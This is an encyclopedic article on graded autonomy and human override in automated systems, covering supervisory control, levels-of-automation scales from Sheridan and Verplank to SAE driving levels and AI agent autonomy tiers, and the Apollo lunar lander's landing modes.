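# Graded autonomy and human override in automated systems: the design of modes, displays and switches

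## How control came to be divided between machines and operators

Many machines do part of a job and leave the rest to a person. An autopilot holds the altitude that a pilot selects. A robot arm on the seabed unscrews a nut after someone at the surface guides it there. An AI agent edits files but asks its user before deleting any. These are all examples of graded autonomy, in which the machine's share of the work can range from none to all of it. Human override refers to the ways a person can stop the machine, correct it or take over the job, using switches, levers, messages or tugs on a control column.

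### The control loop

Keeping anything at a desired value, such as the temperature of a room or the height of an aircraft, requires a loop of four steps: sensing the current state, deciding on a correction, acting, and checking the result. The check is also the first step of the next round.

An autopilot with an altitude-hold function goes round this loop many times a second. A sensor measures the outside air pressure, which gives the altitude. The autopilot compares that figure with the selected altitude, works out how far to raise or lower the nose, and moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down. In its simplest form the rule for the second step is

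pitch command = K₁ × (selected altitude − measured altitude) − K₂ × rate of climb

where K₁ and K₂ are constants that engineers tune to the aircraft. Suppose a gust lifts an aircraft from its selected 10,000 feet to 10,060. The first term turns negative and the nose goes down. As the aircraft sinks back its rate of climb is negative too, so the second term turns positive and eases the nose up before the aircraft shoots past 10,000 feet. The pilot touches nothing.

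The pilot still has several tasks. The pilot has to choose the 10,000 feet, for reasons that are not in the formula, such as a clearance from air traffic control, a mountain or a layer of icy cloud. The pilot also has to set the altimeter to the right reference pressure, or the loop will hold the wrong height. On an aircraft without automatic throttles, the pilot has to supply enough engine power, or the autopilot will keep raising the nose to stay at 10,000 feet while the aircraft loses speed. The pilot also has to notice if the autopilot fails or disengages.

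Altitude hold automates one part of the pilot's work, which Billings (1991) depicted as a set of nested loops in the NASA study *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft's attitude steady, the next holds a heading or an altitude, and the outermost follows the route. Automating a loop spares the pilot some fast, repetitive corrections but adds a device whose settings and displays the pilot must keep track of. Billings concluded that automation had slowed the pace of the pilot's control tasks while raising the mental demands.

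### Supervisory control and four related terms

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and intervenes when needed, while the machine closes the control loop. A pilot with altitude hold engaged is a supervisor. The term comes from a comparison with a manager, who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan did more than anyone to establish it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, distinguished a strict sense from a loose one. In the strict sense, the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and its own motors or valves. In the loose sense, it only turns a command into detailed movements, or condenses data for a display, without any immediate feedback. The two can look identical to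 the operator, but in the loose case nobody checks the result unless the operator does.

An override is any act by which an operator stops, changes or replaces what the automation is doing. The simplest example in Sheridan and Hennessy is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" while the doors are closing automatically.

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input or situation. A Delta DC-9 hit a sea wall short of the runway at Boston. According to Billings, its crew had apparently followed a flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) that was in a mode other than the one for landing approaches.

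Situation awareness is knowing the current state of the system and its surroundings, what that state means and what will happen next. A pilot with situation awareness knows how much fuel is left, how many minutes of flight it allows and whether the aircraft will reach the runway. The crew of a DC-8 at Portland, busy preparing for an emergency landing, lacked this awareness and ran out of fuel.

An operator is "out of the loop" when they no longer follow a process closely enough to take it over well. According to Billings's summary, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 crashed in the Everglades because its crew failed to monitor the flight path while the autopilot was on.

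### The supervisor's five tasks

Sheridan and Hennessy described the job of a person supervising a machine that closes the control loop as a cycle of five tasks. The supervisor first plans, deciding what the computer should control and when it should stop. The supervisor then instructs the computer by putting the plan into a form it can execute, whether by turning an altitude knob or by writing a program. In monitoring, the supervisor watches the automatic operation and adjusts its targets without switching it off. The supervisor intervenes by breaking into the loop to stop one task and start another, handle an emergency or make a repair. Finally, the supervisor learns from the experience how to improve the next plan.

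The time between these tasks varies. Operators alternate quickly between watching and adjusting, take longer to return from an intervention to giving new instructions, and take longest to apply lessons to the next plan. Their work is intermittent and involves more thinking than manual control.

The split between person and computer differs from plant to plant. In a nuclear power station, automatic safeguards insert boron rods or inject coolant when something goes badly wrong, and the operators take the follow-up actions. Operators manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Sheridan's later essay *Automation* adds diagnosing problems as a sixth task, between monitoring and intervening. That seems right, since an operator who knows only that something is wrong does not know which override to use.

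### Early autopilots and the Fitts list

Inventors were trying to automate the innermost loop before the first powered flight in 1903. Hiram Maxim patented a stabilising device in 1891, and Orville Wright won the Collier Trophy in 1913 for demonstrating hands-off flight. The first automatic controllers only kept the wings level. They came to rely on gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep their orientation while the aircraft turns around them. When Wiley Post flew solo round the world in 1933, his autopilot controlled pitch, roll and yaw.

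Even so, autopilots still depended on the pilot. The gyroscope that held the heading drifted, so pilots had to keep resetting it against the magnetic compass. When designers added a pressure sensor for altitude, the pilot had to reach the desired height before setting the device to hold it. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, radio beacons let autopilots follow a track over the ground. Early autopilots handled the passage over a beacon roughly, and Billings reports that pilots who used the function at all tended to return to simple heading control near the beacon for a smoother ride.

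Nobody had yet asked in general terms which jobs machines should do. The US Air Navigation Development Board needed an answer for the air traffic control system it was planning, and paid for a study by ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Fitts, Henneman and colleagues considered four possible systems, ranging from full automation to human control with better displays. They compared humans with machines to choose among these systems.

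People, they judged, surpassed the machines of the day in six abilities:

- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, from cases to a rule
- exercising judgement

Machines surpassed people in five:

- responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly
- doing repetitive, routine work
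- holding information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, which includes computing
- doing many things at once

Some entries rested on measurement. In one experiment, disoriented pilots removed a blindfold, looked at their instruments and needed an average of 1.55 seconds to begin leveling the aircraft. The authors admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

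Later engineers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at") and often read it as a rule for assigning each function to the better performer. It is a poor guide to design, though it describes fairly well what engineers do automate. Routine calculation and steady force went to machines early, and unusual cases stayed with people.

One problem with Fitts's list is its age. Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build, and several of the human advantages they listed have since shrunk or disappeared. Current AI systems recognise patterns, generalise from examples and improvise round obstacles.

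Nehemiah Jordan raised a deeper objection in 1963. To compare a person with a machine at some task, engineers have to describe the task in terms that fit both, and once they can describe it that exactly, they can usually build a machine that does it better. Taken to its conclusion, the comparison leaves the person nothing to do. Jordan held that people and machines complement each other and that those who rank them miss this. Fitts had noticed the same paradox a year earlier and admitted he had fallen into a trap by making a list at all.

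A fixed list also assigns each function permanently, although a controller performs very differently with forty aircraft on the screen than with four. And it assumes that a designer can move one function without affecting the others. When a machine takes over the steering, for example, the pilot becomes a monitor. Monitoring appears on neither side of the list, and Fitts and colleagues thought people were bad at it.

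The chapter containing the list has aged better than the list itself. It warned against assuming that people can watch an automatic system and take over when it breaks down, because they cannot decide well in an emergency unless they understood the traffic situation just before it. It also predicted that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose their manual skill, a worry that Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" made famous in 1983. The chapter proposed that machines monitor people instead. It had only limited evidence for this and called the weakness of human monitors a hypothesis that needed testing, and the foreword noted that not every reader would agree.

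### Remote manipulators and the problem of delay

Shared control also emerged from a separate line of work, because both alternatives to it were impractical. Around 1945 Raymond Goertz and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material. The operator moved one arm outside the sealed cell, and a linkage made a second arm inside copy the motion. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkage, and television replaced the window into the cell, so the operator could work from any distance.

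A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth controlling a machine there sees the effect of a hand movement about 2.6 seconds after making it. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) inserted an artificial delay between the arm the operator moved and the remote arm that followed it. Most operators adopted the same strategy without being told to. They made a small movement, then waited to see its result before moving again. The strategy worked, and Ferrell could predict how long a job would take from trials without delay. Each pause lasts at least one round trip, so a job with twenty pauses takes at least 52 seconds longer at lunar distance, not counting the operator's reaction time. Sending the sense of touch back to the operator makes control harder, because a force that arrives late pushes the hand the wrong way and can make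 the control loop unstable.

Full automation would have removed the delay, but nobody could build it. Many of the jobs are unpredictable or happen only once, as Sheridan pointed out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, and a special machine for each would be too expensive and too heavy. In space, according to Ferrell and Sheridan's *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (1967), the system must therefore cope with both the delay and surroundings that the operator cannot observe directly. Supervisory control deals with the delay by having a computer at the remote site close the fast control loop. The signals between operator and machine then carry goals and reports, which can arrive a few seconds late without causing trouble. Supervisory control also proved useful without any delay, wherever the arm had to react faster than a distant person could, for instance to avoid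 dropping something.

A manipulator system at MIT in the late 1970s divided control between the operator and a program. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut and entered a short program that told it to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the program repeated the turn. The operator could interrupt at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. By then the positions of the stick and the arm no longer matched, and the system had to correct this before manual control could resume. The same laboratory's work on undersea manipulators also produced the ten-level scale that most later gradings of automation start from.

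### Cockpits, control rooms and AI agents

By the 1980s, supervising automated processes had become ordinary work. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes the change in six stages, from a person doing the task by hand to one person supervising several computer-controlled processes at a distance. In power stations and chemical plants, operators sat in a control room and knew the process mainly through instruments. Sheridan remarks that the nuclear industry "discovered" the study of human operators only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

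The Apollo lunar lander had already shown what a digital computer could do between a crew and its engines, and in aircraft computers took over the outer loop as well. Flight management systems followed a stored route and controlled the autopilot, and the airliner crew shrank from three people to two. Billings estimated that some aircraft in 1991 had well over a hundred computers and microprocessors. On the Airbus A320, the pilot's stick sent signals to computers instead of moving the control surfaces directly, and the computers could block commands that would take the aircraft beyond certain limits. These changes gave pilots many more modes to choose from and more to know about each one.

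AI agents are the newest of these machines. An agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by acting through other software, such as by running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. It also works in a loop, reading the output of the last command, then choosing and running the next, while the user plans, gives instructions, checks on it from time to time and sometimes stops it. An agent has a wider range of actions than an altitude hold, which can move only one control surface and whose possible errors engineers can list in advance. With access to a computer account, an agent can do almost anything the account permits, including things that neither its user nor its maker thought of.

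### What the designer has to settle

The designer of an automated system must first decide how much of the task the machine does, such as whether it suggests a new altitude or flies to it. That share may change during the task, so the designer must also decide which modes to include and who or what is allowed to switch between them. The operator needs to see which mode is active and what the machine will do next.

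Designers then have to decide how the operator and machine interact. The machine may have to wait for approval before it acts, or it may go ahead unless the operator objects in time. The operator needs a way to interrupt it, by a switch or by force on the controls, that works under stress and does not trip by accident. As the machine approaches the limit of its abilities, it has to alert the operator early enough for someone who has been thinking about something else to take over. Designers usually decide years before a flight whether the pilot or the computer prevails if the pilot pulls the nose up while the computer pushes it down.

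## Scales for grading how much the machine does

Engineers usually express a machine's share of a task as a numbered level. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT report that lists ten ways to divide a single decision between an operator and a computer.

### Ten levels for one decision

Most later writers copy the list from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which changed some of the original wording. The list is paraphrased below.

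| Level | What the computer does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Chooses and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Chooses whether to follow it |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees | Approves |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a limited time | Can veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
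| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Learns of it by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it judges a report necessary | May learn of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None |

Suppose an undersea robot has to cut one of several cables. At level 3, it marks two likely ones on the screen. At level 4, it marks one, and the operator still decides whether to cut it. At level 5, the robot cuts the cable once the operator presses "yes". At level 6, it cuts after ten seconds unless the operator presses "stop". From level 7 upwards, the operator learns of the cut only after it has been made, if at all.

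Levels 5 and 6 are neighbours on the list, but if the operator is looking at another screen, the robot waits at level 5 and cuts at level 6. Much also depends on how long the operator has to stop the computer, which the level number doesn't specify. The 1978 wording of level 6 gave the operator plenty of time, but by 2000 the time had become "restricted". A veto window of two seconds and one of two minutes both count as level 6, though an operator can do much more with two minutes.

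The numbers rank the levels, but nobody has shown that a step from 2 to 3 adds as much automation as a step from 5 to 6. The computer takes the same action at levels 7 to 9, and only the reporting differs.

### Four stages of a task

Choosing a cable is only part of the job. Someone or something also has to find the cables, work out which is which and move the cutter. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages, and a machine can do more or less of each. In a hospital the stages might look like this:

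- **Gathering information:** a bedside monitor measures blood pressure and temperature and sounds an alert when the readings are abnormal.
- **Analysing it:** software combines the readings with laboratory results into a diagnosis, such as a blood infection.
- **Choosing an action:** a program recommends a drug and a dose.
- **Carrying it out:** an infusion pump delivers the drug.

The stages are largely independent. A hospital can automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to a doctor, or have a doctor enter the diagnosis and let software choose the drug. A description of a machine therefore needs a separate level for each of the four stages.

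The stage that is automated also affects how a person can override the machine. A doctor who doubts an automated diagnosis can order another test before treatment starts. Once an automated pump is giving a drug, the doctor has to stop it, and some of the drug is already in the patient's blood.

None of the four stages covers setting the goal. An altitude hold would score high on all four, even though the pilot chooses the altitude. The scheme omits planning, the first of the supervisor's five tasks, unless the analyst treats it as a separate task with four stages of its own.

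### Combining level and stage into one ranking

To study how more automation affects operators, researchers rank machines by degree of automation, which combines level and stage. All else being equal, a higher level counts as more automation, and so does a later stage, so higher levels at more stages also count as more.

Hospital software can illustrate all three. A program that names one drug has a higher degree of automation than one that lists five, because it works at a higher level within the same stage, choosing an action. A program that picks the treatment has a higher degree than one that makes the diagnosis, if both do their stage entirely alone, because treatment comes later. A program that makes the diagnosis and then picks the drug has a higher degree than one that only suggests possible diagnoses.

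One program might make the diagnosis alone and leave the treatment to the doctor, while another leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and then lists some treatments. The three rules cannot rank these two programs, because the first has the higher level but the second works at the later stage.

Suppose each stage scores 0 if a person does it, 1 for a low level of automation and 2 for a high one, and each score is multiplied by a weight for that stage. The diagnosis program then has a degree of 2 × w₂, where w₂ is the weight of analysis, and the treatment program has a degree of 1 × w₃, where w₃ is the weight of choosing an action. The rule about later stages requires only that w₃ be larger than w₂. If w₃ is one and a half times w₂, the diagnosis program has the higher degree of automation. If it is three times w₂, the treatment program does. Setting the weights would require measuring how much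 automation each stage and level contributes, and there is no accepted way to do that. The degree of automation can therefore rank many pairs of machines but not all of them.

### Cars, trains and ships

Industries have written their own scales, mostly to settle who has to do what. The current edition of the driving scale, SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also works only under certain conditions, but can reach a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop, without help.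 A Level 5 system has no such restriction on where and when it can drive.

The scale thus grades the roles that a feature's design assigns to the driver and the system, not how they actually behave. In SAE International's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, still has the role of driver. The level also applies only to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. It does not indicate how well the system drives or how wide its permitted conditions are. A shuttle confined to one street and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be Level 4.

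SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and some kinds of lane-keeping assistance from the scale on the grounds that they step in only for a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged. This makes sense for a scale of roles, but it leaves a large gap for anyone designing an override, because emergency braking may conflict with what the driver wants to do.

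The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 has caused the most trouble. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an article from the same organisation, describes clarifying this boundary as the main change in the 2021 edition, which also added terms for remote support. The International Organization for Standardization publishes an equivalent document (ISO/SAE, 2021) and has since marked it for revision.

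Urban railways use the grades of automation defined in the international standard IEC 62290. In grade 1 a driver runs the train while equipment enforces speed limits and stop signals. In grade 2 the train drives itself between stations, and a driver in the cab watches the track, usually works the doors and takes over if something fails. In grade 3 there is no driver, but an attendant on board handles doors and emergencies. Grade 4 needs no staff on the train. The grades show which duties remain for people on board, which a railway needs to know to plan its staffing. They don't cover the controllers in the operations centre, who matter more when there are fewer staff on the train, or the fences and platform doors that keep people off the track and make driverless running much easier than on a road.

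The International Maritime Organization used four degrees of ship autonomy when it reviewed its regulations between 2018 and 2021. A degree one ship has some automated functions and a crew on board ready to take control. At degree two, people control the ship from another location but a crew remains on board, and at degree three no crew is aboard. At degree four, the ship's own system makes the decisions. A ship's degree depends on both where the people are and who decides, so a higher degree doesn't always mean more automation. A ship that a person on shore steers by hand, with nobody aboard, is at degree three, although its computer may do far less than that of a degree one ship that navigates by computer for hours while its crew stands by.

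### A scale for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement. It names each of its five levels after the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent when needed |
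| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the shared plan and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and asks for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off certain actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

To show that the level is a design choice, Feng and colleagues imagine giving one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, the same request at every level. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 2, the user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. The difference between levels 3 and 4 is subtler. When it is time to write the report, a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent has already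 picked a format and asks the user to approve it. At level 5, the user gets a finished report.

A very capable agent can therefore have low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. A program that can only do sums, but does them all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. So the autonomy level alone is a poor guide to danger. An observer can do little about a level 5 agent except switch it off, but in a sealed test environment that agent may do less harm than a level 4 agent with a user's passwords.

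A level 4 agent would fall at several levels of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. It needs approval for the actions on its list, which is level 5, and takes the rest without asking, which is level 7 or higher. Its safety depends largely on which actions are on the list.

Feng and colleagues' proposed test for assigning a level fits their definition less well, because it partly measures skill, which the scale was supposed to keep separate from autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds increasing help from a user until the agent succeeds often enough, and assigns the level based on how much help it needed. An unskilled agent built to run unattended would fail alone and receive a low level of autonomy, even though in normal use it would still act without asking anyone.

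*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person asks it to, whereas at Feng and colleagues' level 3 the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative.

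### Do levels help designers?

Several airlines wrote levels of automation into their cockpit policies and later dropped them, according to a 2013 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning quote in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The airlines concluded that cockpit automation could not be ranked on a single scale, because pilots can switch the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle on and off separately. One pilot may steer by hand while the throttle holds the speed, and another may set the thrust by hand while the autopilot steers. Neither is clearly a higher level of automation, and a single number would not show which job the pilot is doing. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

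Jamieson and Skraaning report a similar case from oil drilling. A technical group had discussed levels of automation over five or six meetings, but when a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, nobody did. This is an anecdote from one workshop, so it is weaker evidence than the experience of the airlines, which had trained and flown with their levels.

Splitting the scale into stages does not make it work here, because the autopilot and the automatic throttle each sense, calculate and act, so the designer would need a separate set of levels for each function. Jamieson and Skraaning expect that with enough of this detail the scale would only describe individual machines and no longer support general predictions.

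Critics also object that a ladder, like the Fitts list, makes automation look like a simple transfer of work from person to machine. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues count this idea among *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, along with the idea that autonomy has only one dimension. This is a fair warning to readers of the scales, though Parasuraman and colleagues had already made the same point. Four levels per machine still give a designer no way to record the new work that automation creates, such as checking the diagnosis program's output.

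Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, would start from interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine each need from the other to do their part. For the cable-cutting robot, a designer might ask what the operator has to see before trusting the robot's choice of cable, and how the operator could point to a different one. Jamieson and Skraaning faced similar questions when working on highly automated nuclear plants. For example, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many small automatic systems or with a single one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found nothing useful on either question in the research on levels.

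In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues against the assumption, which had also appeared in Shneiderman's own textbook, that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman instead plots automation and human control on separate axes. Airbags are high in automation and low in human control, since nobody could react in time, while piano playing is the reverse. For complicated tasks in varied conditions, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both, as in surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise cuts.

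Shneiderman's second axis is a useful correction when someone applies one level of automation to an entire job, but it doesn't refute Sheridan and Verplank's list as a way to grade a single decision. In a single decision, more automation does mean less human control, since an airbag either waits for the driver or does not. Over a whole task, automation and human control can both be high because they can apply to different functions. A camera sets focus and exposure faster than any photographer could, while the photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment.

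The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized the use of levels in 2012. In a report quoted by Shneiderman, the board found that their use "as a scientific grounding for a developmental roadmap has been unproductive". It recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels and instead lay out which functions people and computers perform, and how the division changes during a mission. The board was criticizing levels as a planning tool. A roadmap based on levels makes level 8, at which the machine reports only when asked, look like the next goal after level 7, whether or not anyone wants such a machine. Sheridan also remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

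Defenders reply that designers need some vocabulary for comparing one design with another. David Kaber of North Carolina State University made the fullest recent case in the opening paper of a journal issue on the dispute. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that the paper takes up several criticisms, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber still wants to refine the levels rather than drop them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber argues that the levels are handy, that researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and that SAE International's adoption of a scale shows the levels' worth.

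Rating each task separately is useful for comparing systems but much less useful for predicting performance. A hospital can compare two products using a clear statement such as "level 5 for the choice of drug, level 1 for the diagnosis", but predicting how doctors will perform with either product takes evidence. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that a higher degree of automation tends to help performance in normal operation and hurt it when the machine fails. But Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and that those four show little sign of a consistent pattern. They suspect that the concept itself is at fault and that finer levels will not help.

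Some recent scales for AI agents keep autonomy levels but add other measures. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes six levels for coding agents, starting with an agent that only suggests changes. At level 4, the user begins to run many agents in parallel. A programmer can reach that level without giving any single agent more freedom, so Osmani proposes one axis for the independence of each agent and another for the coordination of many.

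*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an autonomy tier and also describes the setting it works in, the kinds of action it can take and the controls that contain it. The tiers run from T0 to T4 and, like the driving levels, depend partly on who takes over when the agent cannot continue. At T2, a loan agent fills in an application but pauses for a person's approval before each write to a bank system. At T4, a card-fraud system declines payments within milliseconds under preset rules, without a person's approval.

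Unlike the driving scale, this one considers what people actually do. If the logs show staff approving everything by reflex, the bank's claim to a tier fails. Hsu and colleagues also describe each installation rather than the product as a whole, because an agent that can only read data in a test environment poses a different risk from the same agent with working credentials for the bank's live systems.

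## Modes between manual and automatic, and who changes them

A level of automation describes one division of the work. Many machines offer several divisions, each with its own mode, and allow switching between them during the job. The Apollo lunar lander is a good example because its computer had only five landing programs, and each gave the commander a clearly defined share of the flying.

### The lunar lander's five programs

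The lander descended on a single large engine. Far from the surface, the engine pointed forward to brake the craft. Close to the surface, it pointed down to hold the craft up, and tilting the craft pushed it sideways. Someone or something had to control both the attitude (which way the craft was tilted) and the thrust.

*Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* (Ragsdale, 2019), a memo by an engineer who worked on the crews' training simulator, describes how the five programs divided these jobs.

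| Program | Phase | Computer controls | Commander controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| P63 | Braking, from about 50,000 to 7,300 feet | Attitude and thrust | Nothing, but monitors |
| P64 | Approach, down to about 100 feet | Attitude and thrust | The landing point |
| P65 | Automatic landing | Attitude and thrust | Nothing, but monitors |
| P66 | Semi-automatic landing | Thrust | Attitude and rate of descent |
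| P67 | Manual landing | Neither | Attitude and thrust |

P63 cut the speed from about 5,560 feet per second to 450. In P64 the craft pitched forward until the crew could see the ground ahead. The computer displayed an angle, and the commander looked past the matching mark on a scale etched into the window to see where the craft would land. If the spot looked bad, he could tilt the joystick to shift it, and the computer would steer for the new one. If the crew did not intervene, P65 would then stop all horizontal motion and lower the craft to the ground at 3 feet per second.

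The commander used two switches to leave automatic flight. The first changed the autopilot from Auto to Attitude Hold. In Attitude Hold, even "manual" steering went through the computer, which rotated the craft when the commander moved the joystick, then stopped the rotation and held the new attitude when he let go. The second was a spring-loaded switch for the rate of descent, and flicking it started P66. Each click changed the rate by one foot per second, so a commander sinking at 5 feet per second could slow to 3 with two upward clicks.

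On the first landing, the commander could not switch back from P66 to P65. Once he had taken over, he had to finish the landing in P66 or abort to orbit, which remained possible until touchdown.

P67 failed because of the link between tilt and thrust. To descend at a steady rate, the upward part of the thrust has to equal the craft's weight on the Moon:

T × cos θ = m × g

where T is the thrust, θ the tilt from vertical, m the mass and g the Moon's gravity. At a tilt of 20 degrees, cos θ is 0.94, so the engine has to push about 6% harder or the craft sinks faster. The mass also falls as the engine burns propellant. In P67 the commander would have had to correct the throttle for all this by hand while looking for a place to land. Simulations showed that the workload was too high, and NASA dropped the option before Apollo 11.

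P66 left that arithmetic to the computer, but the commander's steering still disturbed the throttle control he had handed over. In *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, Eyles (2004) explains that the craft's motion sensors sat about four feet in front of its centre of mass. When the commander tilted the craft quickly, the sensors swung up or down, and the computer mistook the swing for a change in the rate of descent and moved the throttle. On Apollo 11 and 12 the thrust fluctuated by about 25% during the final descent. Eyles, who had programmed the throttle routine, traces part of the problem to a wrong figure for the engine's delay, which had left the throttle barely stable.

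### Why every crew landed in P66

Apollo 11 entered program P64 at 7,400 feet, descending at 125 feet per second. The computer then raised three overload alarms within 40 seconds. Neil Armstrong would normally have spent this time studying the landing site, but he said afterwards that the alarms had kept the crew's attention inside the cabin. When he did look out, the scale on the window pointed just short of a large crater surrounded by boulders.

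At 650 feet Armstrong switched to Attitude Hold and brought the craft upright, so it kept its forward speed and skimmed over the rocks. Twelve seconds later, at 430 feet, he flicked the descent-rate switch and entered P66. (These are Eyles's figures; Ragsdale gives 700 and 400 feet.) He nearly levelled off at 300 feet and again at 80, and landed 2 minutes and 20 seconds after entering P66, sinking at about 2 feet per second. About 40 seconds of propellant remained, and the rules would have required an abort 20 seconds later. The alarms had stopped because P66 put less load on the computer.

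Ragsdale thinks Apollo 11 would probably have crashed in P65 without help from the crew. The computer's estimate of its position was off by about four miles, and it could not detect boulders. Armstrong took over before P65 would have begun, and he could have moved the landing point during P64, although he had said before the flight that he did not plan to.

The position error cannot explain why the other five crews also chose P66. On Apollo 12 the crew entered a correction during braking, and when the craft pitched forward Pete Conrad saw the target crater straight ahead, but he still landed in P66. P66 let a commander pick the last stretch of ground by eye without having to manage the engine, and Ragsdale concludes that this combination worked best. Nobody flew P65 to the surface, so the landings offer no direct comparison between the two modes. The crews seem to have grown more willing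 to leave the steering to the computer. According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Landing Point Designation*, the height at which commanders switched to Attitude Hold fell from 550 feet to 240 over the missions.

NASA eventually deleted P65 and P67 to free memory, and programmers added some automation to P66. If the commander switched from Attitude Hold back to Auto, the computer now brought the craft to a hover. The astronaut John Young suggested continuously showing the commander the spot over which the craft would stop if he switched at that moment. A version worked well in the simulator but never flew.

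Two settings that are each sensible on their own can also conflict. When the Apollo 11 lander docked with the command module in lunar orbit, the two craft were slightly out of line and both were in Attitude Hold. Each fired its thrusters to keep its own attitude, so they pulled against each other until Armstrong realised what was happening and switched off Attitude Hold in the lander.

### The Space Shuttle

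The lander's commander could choose Auto or Attitude Hold separately for pitch, roll and yaw. The Space Shuttle's pilots had a similar choice, but the designers had ruled out combinations in which the pilot and the computer would have worked against each other. Pilots could steer pitch by hand while the computer handled roll and yaw, or the reverse, but roll and yaw had to be in the same mode because each affects the other in flight through air. The speedbrake, a surface that adds drag, had to be automatic whenever pitch was.

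On the Shuttle's first flight, in 1981, the plan was to leave the computer in control until the craft had slowed below the speed of sound. At about Mach 20, during the first of several planned rolls from one side to the other, the craft began to oscillate in yaw. John Young switched to manual steering and stopped the oscillation. He took over for each remaining roll, then returned to Auto once the guidance needles had centred. The Shuttle's controls allowed pilots to switch back and forth between manual and automatic, which the lander's original P66 did not.

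The Shuttle also had an automatic landing system, but in 135 flights no crew used it all the way to the ground. The third mission, STS-3, came closest. According to Ragsdale, the system flew the approach down to about 125 feet, and switching to manual control at that point caused a severe pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections come too late and amplify the motion they are meant to stop. Armstrong had about two and a half minutes of steering before touchdown to get used to his craft's responses. A pilot who takes over at 125 feet has only seconds, so an override that is harmless higher up may be dangerous near the ground. On later flights the pilots took over near the start of the final turn towards the runway and steered by hand from there.

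### The designer, the operator or the machine

The lander's computer switched from P63 to P64 by itself when the craft reached the planned conditions. The commander decided when to enter P66, and the designers had ruled out a return from P66 to P65.

With fixed automation, the designer decides in advance how to divide the work between human and machine. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists three traditional ways to do this: give each function to whichever performs it better (the usual reading of the Fitts list), automate everything that can be automated, or choose the cheapest division. All three share the Fitts list's weakness that the division stays the same in quiet and busy periods.

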